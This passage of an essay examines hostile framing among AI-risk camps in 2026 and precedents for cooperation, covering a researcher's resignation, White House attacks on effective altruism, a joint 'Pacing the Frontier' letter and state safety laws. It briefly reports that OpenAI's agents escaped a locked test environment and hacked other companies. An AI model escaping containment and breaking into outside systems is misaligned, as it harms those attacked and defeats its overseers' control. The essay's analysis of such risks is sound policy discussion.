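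The industry is also gaining members unlike the old utilities. TerraPower was the first advanced reactor developer to join INPO (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). Like the utilities, such firms have reason to fear a competitor's accident, but they sell competing designs, so they may be less willing to share their mistakes. If they ignore INPO as Philadelphia Electric did, INPO will again need a regulator prepared to close a plant.

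## How far the dispute over AI risk has become a fight between enemies

American utilities all feared an accident that would close every plant, but people who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) fear different things, and some think the other side's fears are fake. In September 2026 the Trump administration adopted that suspicion and began attacking a movement by name. But that same month, some of the researchers and executives closest to the dispute publicly conceded each other's points.

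### Who the camps are

One camp fears that people will lose control of AI systems much smarter than their makers. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes time is running out to stop such a system from wiping out humanity, according to KPBS (2025). This camp has long quarreled within itself over Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen reports that some people close to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down, call Anthropic hypocritical for building what it says is dangerous. Others, especially around the funder Coefficient Giving, see Anthropic as the cautious company that might prevent a catastrophe. Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving funds his employer.

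Another camp stresses the harm AI does now. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, internetofbugs speaks for the "Skeptics", who say AI is "actively harming people RIGHT NOW" through disinformation, sexual images made without consent, faulty facial recognition and invented court cases. Justen traces this camp to research that Timnit Gebru and others did on biased algorithms in the 2010s. It has since merged into a broader left-leaning opposition that, in Justen's view, dislikes AI products more than many people who fear extinction do. Its members often complain that talk of extinction distracts from present victims, but some researchers from the two camps have worked together.

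Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. Their movement began on Twitter in late 2022, when an anonymous founder wrote of following the "will of the universe". Most now argue more practically that delay means lost lives and discoveries, and that regulation gives governments too much power and protects large companies from small ones. The investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a Trump adviser, are prominent examples. The title of Doescher (2026), *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, expresses the camp's main worry.

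The companies are divided. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have joined Anthropic's Dario Amodei in calling for slower development. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are instead trying to win over a hostile public by talking about AI's benefits.

Populists distrust all of these people. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun describes "AI populists" who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gather power. In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. On the right, Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene worry about jobs, children and religious values. On the left, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren have sided with them against an attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Transformer's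 *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favourably overall than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The article argues that safety advocates have kept their distance from this anger because they feared new laws would address jobs and surveillance instead of extinction risk.

The camps line up differently depending on the question. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* points out that AI's boosters and those who fear extinction both expect extremely rapid progress and think that people who deny this are harming society. Opponents on regulation may therefore be allies on forecasting, which makes it harder to treat any one camp as the enemy on everything.

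### What the accusations allege

"Doomer" mocks people for being gloomy but doesn't accuse them of bad character. Reporters use similar words without much malice, as in *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, a newsletter from The Information about a researcher's warnings. "Doomer cult" is worse, because calling a group a cult suggests that its arguments don't deserve consideration.

Accelerationists accuse companies such as Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to an industry's own advantage. They say these companies talk about safety to win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Anyone can check this against a particular bill by estimating what it would cost a small company. The charge becomes enemy framing when the speaker adds that the company does not believe its own warnings.

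The claim that safety advocates are running a paid campaign also has some basis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays popular video makers to cover the dangers of AI. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, so ControlAI bought much of its audience. But charities also buy advertisements, and paying to spread a message is not evidence that the payer doesn't believe it.

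Attacks also come from other sides. internetofbugs calls the worldviews of "doomers" Orwellian. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* attributes a desire for power to every camp. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, Bannon accused "tech bros" of turning the president's supporters away from him "while they line their pockets". Bannon and Sacks both back Trump, so enemy framing can cause divisions within a political party as well as between parties.

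### A resignation and the backlash

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on Twitter that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his first post: "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon also wrote that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". These accusations are grave, but they concern the companies' conduct, which the companies could change.

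Senior people at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. According to paddo, Amodei said that he shared most of Coxon's views, but his plan was for Anthropic to keep building. He and Coxon still disagree deeply over whether a company that believes in such a danger should continue, but neither had to think the other wicked to disagree.

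People outside the laboratories reacted more harshly. Within a week the thread had well over 100 million views, and the administration had begun to attack effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members work on AI safety. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump told Huang that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". Calling it a hoax accuses people of lying as well as of being wrong.

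Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the effective altruism movement used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military "into submission" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists "as the enemy".

The plainest enemy framing was in a memo that circulated in the White House later that month. Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, report that a political adviser to Trump wrote it. It claims that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. It names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, although he has said he is not a member. It also brings up abortion, veganism and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. None of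 this addresses whether an AI system could escape human control, but it gives conservatives reasons to distrust the people who say it could.

Some of the hostility came from within the field. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel denied that Coxon's resignation was spontaneous and accused him of taking part in a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Goertzel noted that Coxon had reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation close to effective altruism, before he worked at either company, and argued that Coxon had therefore brought his fears to the job instead of acquiring them there. But Goertzel also called the exact sum "online gossip", said that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and praised his technical ability. His criticism is milder than the White House memo, but it still encourages readers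 to judge the warning by Coxon's associations.

### Who drove the backlash

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is the most detailed account of the backlash, though it appeared in Model Republic, a newsletter that takes the AI safety side in the dispute. Using AI tools, Tyler Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

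Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts tied to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that the AI industry supports. He concluded that the charge of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, and that a few critics on the left dismissed the fears as industry hype.

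Johnston's evidence shows that many of the accusers had money at stake. It is weaker evidence that they coordinated, because people who read the same news often react at the same time. He searched for attacks on the safety camp, so his figures cannot show whether that camp was any kinder to its opponents. The nine lines of attack were also not all enemy framing. One was the ordinary legal argument that existing liability law can serve the purpose of new regulation.

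The resignation also brought existing complaints to a much larger audience. In July, Decker (2026) had already argued in *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* that Anthropic's lobbying brought on heavy-handed government restrictions.

Forlini reports a worry that the attacks could break up the emerging agreement on AI rules. There was little sign of this by late September, when Curi and Caputo still described AI safety as a bipartisan concern. Forlini also suggests that the attacks may have backfired, citing a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But the poll result could equally be explained by Coxon's warning, which had been in the news for weeks. Trump also had reasons unrelated to effective altruists for rejecting a slowdown, including competition with China and a stock market that depended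 heavily on AI companies.

Only one small episode links personal dislike to a conversation that never took place. Months before the memo, some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump. White House officials advised against it because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The remark is not a moral accusation, and the account comes from one unnamed official. Still, it suggests that personal contempt can shut a critic out before anyone discusses a rule.

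### Whether the public sees AI as a moral matter

Many voters have opinions about AI, though few follow the quarrels among AI researchers. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examines how far those opinions are moral convictions. The team first analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that they moralized AI about as much as genetically modified food and vaccines, with AI ranking above both. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to the team's summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. However, headlines show how journalists write, and a story about fraud or a lawsuit may use moral language regardless of how its readers feel about AI.

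The researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans about uses such as AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Few people opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four uses it covered: art, companionship and legal work.

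A single general attitude towards AI also explained people's answers about these very different uses better than a separate attitude to each use did. The team takes this as a sign that people react morally first and find reasons afterwards.

In the last study, some of the same people did a grading task in which using AI could benefit them. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher for moralization used it 42 percent less. (Someone one standard deviation above average scores higher than about five people in six.) People had taken the survey up to 573 days before the task, so they had not made up a moral objection afterward to excuse their choice. But those who used AI less may also have doubted that it would grade well, or had less practice with it, and either could explain part of the difference.

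These results measure what the public thinks of AI products, not hatred between expert camps. Someone can refuse an AI companion on principle without hating the people who make it. The objection that Royzman and colleagues raised about modified food could also be raised about these surveys: people asked to imagine beneficial AI may still be picturing the harmful kind.

People can also have good reasons for refusing to weigh benefits. Someone who thinks it wrong to train a model on artists' work without permission will still think so if the model proves useful, just as most people condemn a theft even when the thief spends the money well. The team's summary largely overlooks such people. It says that when someone's several reasons against AI fail under mild scrutiny, "You're watching someone feel," a line that a company could use to dismiss almost any critic.

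Michael Inzlicht, the psychologist who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, is not neutral either. In his introduction to her essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he called AI "normal technology" and complained that otherwise smart people "lose their minds" when someone praises it. She takes the objection more seriously in her follow-up, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). By Inzlicht's account, she agrees there that refusing AI on principle could be reasonable, then asks whether it actually is.

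There is also evidence that people distinguish between uses of AI. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to judge 12 uses each, from a total of 100. Participants ticked whether a use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural and whether it reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was. Average ratings across uses ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, and the five qualities predicted them very accurately. Some people may have ticked "risky" because they already disliked a use, but a general disgust at AI would not produce such varied ratings.

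The two findings are compatible because one person can be more hostile than another to every use of AI, while both object more to an AI judge than to an AI scheduler. The differences between uses are more helpful to anyone writing a rule. A label can make AI-generated art less dishonest, and a law can make a named person answer for a decision an AI system helped make. Neither would satisfy someone who thinks all AI is wrong, but Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found few people who oppose it outright.

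### Threats and violence

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama of Texas with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a court appearance the next month.

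Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee. He showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it and said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. He left without violence and was not arrested. That same month, another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin the children of its staff as "punishment" for a theft he blamed on the company. Qureshi also mentions gunfire at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre.

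The grievances behind these incidents seem to have varied, so it would be wrong to blame them all on warnings about extinction. The manifesto and the threat against employees' children both treated people as deserving violence, which goes well beyond criticizing what the companies do. But nobody has shown that harsh public language caused either one, and the evidence about Moreno-Gama's mental health makes his case especially hard to interpret.

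Ellis and colleagues report that executives have responded by reviewing their security and reconsidering how they talk about their products. Sun thinks the response has to be economic, because people will keep venting their anger until they feel they share in what AI earns. Threats may also affect what researchers are willing to say. Abuse kept some virologists from speaking publicly, and if AI researchers also fell silent, there would be fewer exchanges like the one between Coxon and Hubinger, who discussed the danger openly under their own names.

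## What opposed camps in AI have agreed on, and which precedents apply

Coxon and Hubinger could discuss the danger openly in part because they had worked at the same company and shared most of their assumptions. People who study AI's harms from different starting points rarely have such conversations. Most of them work in either AI safety, which studies how to keep capable systems under control, or AI ethics, which studies bias, accountability and the harm AI already does.

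### Researchers who ignore each other

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. Only 609 of the 6,442 dealt with both. Among researchers with more than one paper, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same category.

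This separation is not necessarily evidence of a feud, because specialists in most subjects write mainly with their own colleagues, and Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with any other pair of neighbouring fields. They also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appeared on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so most of this dependence comes from how scientists collaborate in general. Better evidence of a gap is that five links could connect 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

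Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers say about the other field. They distinguish four ways of dealing with it:

- Radical confrontation tries to discredit the other field.
- Disengagement avoids its arguments.
- Compartmentalized coexistence acknowledges its concerns without discussing where the two conflict.
- Critical bridging looks for common problems while keeping real disagreements in view.

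Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers and had a language model score all but 19, whose full text they could not get. The model classed 95.4 percent of the scored papers as disengagement and the rest as coexistence (72 papers), bridging (59) or confrontation (32). These three counts are approximate, because when the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately until they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores.

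Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48 percent against 0.34 percent). But this category includes papers that only criticize the other field's view of the problem, for example by arguing that fears of losing control are based on abilities AI systems lack. Enemy framing therefore probably appears in fewer than one paper in a hundred, although the study did not cover social media, where people are ruder.

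Differences in training, rather than hostility, may explain some of the silence. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the fields work on shared problems without first merging their communities or philosophies. For instance, researchers in both fields doubt that safety tests measure what they are meant to, and they could write a joint account of what such tests can establish. They could also study how safeguards interfere with each other, since some methods of reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalized groups. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that a model passes only if it both resists misuse and treats groups fairly. Nobody has shown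 that such projects reduce hostility, but they would at least give researchers a reason to read each other's work.

An earlier paper, *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), disputes that people's views on AI divide into two camps. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models, and some ethics researchers objected that it neglected harms already happening. The paper argues that views on AI are much more varied than that quarrel suggested. When people sort themselves into two groups, they stereotype each other, and those who partly agree with the other side keep quiet because they think they are alone. The paper recommends becoming a "surprising validator", someone who says publicly when the other side is right.

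### A letter that rivals signed

In July 2026 employees of competing AI companies did something close to this. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One early copy lists 1,171 people, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

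People with different expectations of AI could sign the letter because it asks for the option of slowing down without saying when anyone should use it. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Another, Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher known for work on the social harms of language models, began her comment more cautiously, with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". Because the letter asks only for an option, it is not yet a binding safety rule. Only employees of AI companies could sign, so it is not evidence that outside critics agree.

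Accidents probably did more than hostility to produce the letter. A week before it appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios reports that the breach rattled Altman and made OpenAI pause its own training. The White House campaign against effective altruism began in September, after the letter, so it did not contribute.

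An earlier letter had more to do with a hostile act. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies then urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Punishing Anthropic had brought its rivals' staff to its side, but their support did not commit their employers, which were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement Anthropic had refused.

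### An accord in the month of the insults

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

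Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Anthropic joined the meeting in the same month that a White House memo attacked the company's chief executive and the movement around him. Enemy framing did not make every agreement impossible, but neither side gave up much. Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and the administration avoided binding rules, though it was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine. The public alarm after Coxon's resignation may have hurried the signing, but there is no sign that the attacks did.

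*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for companies to slow down and for the United States to seek coordination with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law in November. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and regulate the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

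Altman and Musk had already joined the call to slow down, and some people who fear extinction also take Amodei's plan seriously. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the plan's principles one by one, though Mowshowitz is frustrated that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Accelerationists in the government are the main obstacle. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He had told CBS News in September that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

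Congress could answer the objection about regulatory capture by exempting small companies. If Sacks then dropped his opposition, his real concern was probably the cost to small competitors, but no exemption would satisfy him if he still thought the warnings of danger were a ploy. So far it is hard to show that suspicion of Amodei's motives changed the outcome, because Sacks and Trump had other reasons to oppose regulation.

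Contempt for the people making the proposal may still hurt it. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes both Congress and Trump as slow to act on the executives' warnings. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October lawmakers and White House officials saw AI leaders as a political liability. A politician who wants the same law as Amodei might therefore avoid being publicly associated with him.

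### A limit that two rivals measure differently

In late November OpenAI proposed a limit of its own. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that the whole industry measure AI by perplexity (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, and better models score lower. A week later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

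Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If the laboratories agreed to stop at a perplexity of 5, one of them could stop there and then improve its model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. The model might become far more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed.

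Neither company has bound itself to the limit, and outsiders have had little time to respond. Still, the exchange is a good example of how adversaries can disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, but Kaplan criticised the measure without questioning OpenAI's motives, so OpenAI can reply by suggesting a better measure.

### What three states require

State laws go further than any of these proposals, because companies have to obey them. Anthropic backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder). *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the first two. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From January 2027 New York will require safety frameworks,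 and incident reports within 72 hours, from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

California passed its law, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 following a bitter lobbying fight. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the vetoed bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written that bill, drew on the group's report for SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. As in Cambridge, the stricter proposal failed and a narrower one passed after a panel had studied the subject. The lobbying fight may have brought the issue to Newsom's attention, but it did not produce the compromise.

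These laws only partly count as shared safety rules. Anthropic supports them, but other companies may comply without accepting them, and some accelerationists want the federal government to override them. Many people who fear extinction think disclosure is far too little. Only California's law has been in force long enough for anyone to break it, so it is too early to say whether any of the three will last.

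### Agreeing without the same forecast

Another advantage of disclosure is that people can support it without agreeing on how soon powerful AI will arrive. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the "AI 2027" forecast of superhuman AI within a few years, and his colleagues published a joint essay in Asterisk magazine with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies. The essay lists points they agree on, including that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that transparency and auditing help. The agreement is not binding, but the two sides reached it without giving up the opposing forecasts they had publicly defended.

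Measures against particular attacks could appeal even more widely. Anthropic (2026) proposes that governments invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. Accelerationists could support this too, because it protects people without slowing AI.

### A review board for AI

In Cambridge, nine residents had four months to improve a set of federal rules, with the backing of a council that could ban the research. A similar board could hear companies and critics question each other's evidence about an AI system, then decide who should bear the remaining risk. It would also address the complaint that people harmed by AI have no say. Bristow and colleagues suggest processes for democratic input, but only for some decisions.

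The comparison fails mainly because AI has no agreed test of safety. The Cambridge board could require bacteria weakened to the EK2 level, but there is no version of a powerful AI model that both camps would accept as safe. Members of a similar board for AI would hear experts disagree about whether a test was meaningful before they considered its result.

AI also changes faster than a board can deliberate. In April, Anthropic announced that a model had taught itself to find long-hidden security flaws. Less than four months later, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. A board that began work in April and took as long as Cambridge's would have been finishing its report when OpenAI's disclosure made it out of date. A city also has less power over AI. Cambridge could keep an experiment out of its laboratories, but its residents can use a model trained anywhere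 in the world. A board would therefore need the backing of a state or national government, and a standing membership so that it could revise its rules quickly.

### Inspection by rivals

Nuclear utilities inspected one another because an accident at one plant could shut them all down. AI companies have less reason to fear that a competitor's accident would shut them down. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents escaped, but no government stopped its competitors, which could have used the time to catch up. A much worse accident might change this.

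Commercial stakes make inspection harder too, because AI companies compete for the same customers, which the utilities rarely did. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and speaks of a possible market of $30 trillion. Anthropic would hardly let an inspector from OpenAI study how it trains its models. The evaluators in Amodei's plan could avoid this problem if they worked for an independent body, though they might know less than a rival's engineers about where to look. Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law unless the government approves.

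INPO also needed a regulator that could close a plant, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. The White House accord has no such threat behind it. Amodei has called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, and company inspections would have a better chance of working with such an agency behind them. INPO seems the most useful precedent for making companies safer, because it doesn't require agreement about superintelligence. It is much less likely to satisfy critics, since INPO never admitted its own.

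### A warning before anyone depends on the work

The biologists who called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had stopped or postponed their own. People who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have mostly kept building AI, because each company fears the others would continue if it stopped. Insiders and critics could sign the warning about mirror life together partly because few jobs depended on the work. By contrast, Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

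A narrower warning would fit better, in which companies and their critics jointly oppose letting an AI system design and train its successors without meaningful human oversight. This is close to Amodei's speed limit. No company has yet admitted to the practice, so giving it up would be easier now than later. But the opportunity may not last, since Anthropic said in June that its AI was writing more than 80 percent of its code. A company could also end meaningful oversight gradually by reducing the human role in the work.

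Coordination between rival states is harder still. A government might secretly break an AI treaty, as the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention. After Chernobyl, Soviet and Western operators did agree to inspect each other's nuclear power stations, but neither side feared that better reactors would help the other win a war. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, so American negotiators would be asking China to trust them while showing that they don't trust China. The two governments have agreed to set up an incident hotline, a more modest start that would let each warn the other without having to slow its own AI development.

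### Whether civility favours the companies

Calls for common ground can benefit the companies, which have far more money and political access than most of their critics. If critics soften their language while the companies keep writing the rules, only the critics give something up. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the man winning that competition should decide how to control it.

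This is a strong objection to letting companies regulate themselves, and the history of INPO supports it, since the industry's own inspections may have spared utilities from stricter public rules. It is a weaker defence of enemy framing, because Karpf argues that Amodei has too much power even if his concern is genuine. A reader who likes Amodei can accept that argument, but would probably reject a claim that he is lying.

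Critics also need to be free to make true accusations. If a company hides an accident, reporting that provides evidence for a stricter rule, however harsh it sounds. Critics who gave up enemy framing would mainly lose attention, and they would need some other power in its place. In Cambridge they had a council that could ban the research, and in the nuclear hearings they could cross-examine the government's experts. The state laws give outsiders much less power. The audits in Illinois, for example, will help critics only if they can read the results and question the auditors.
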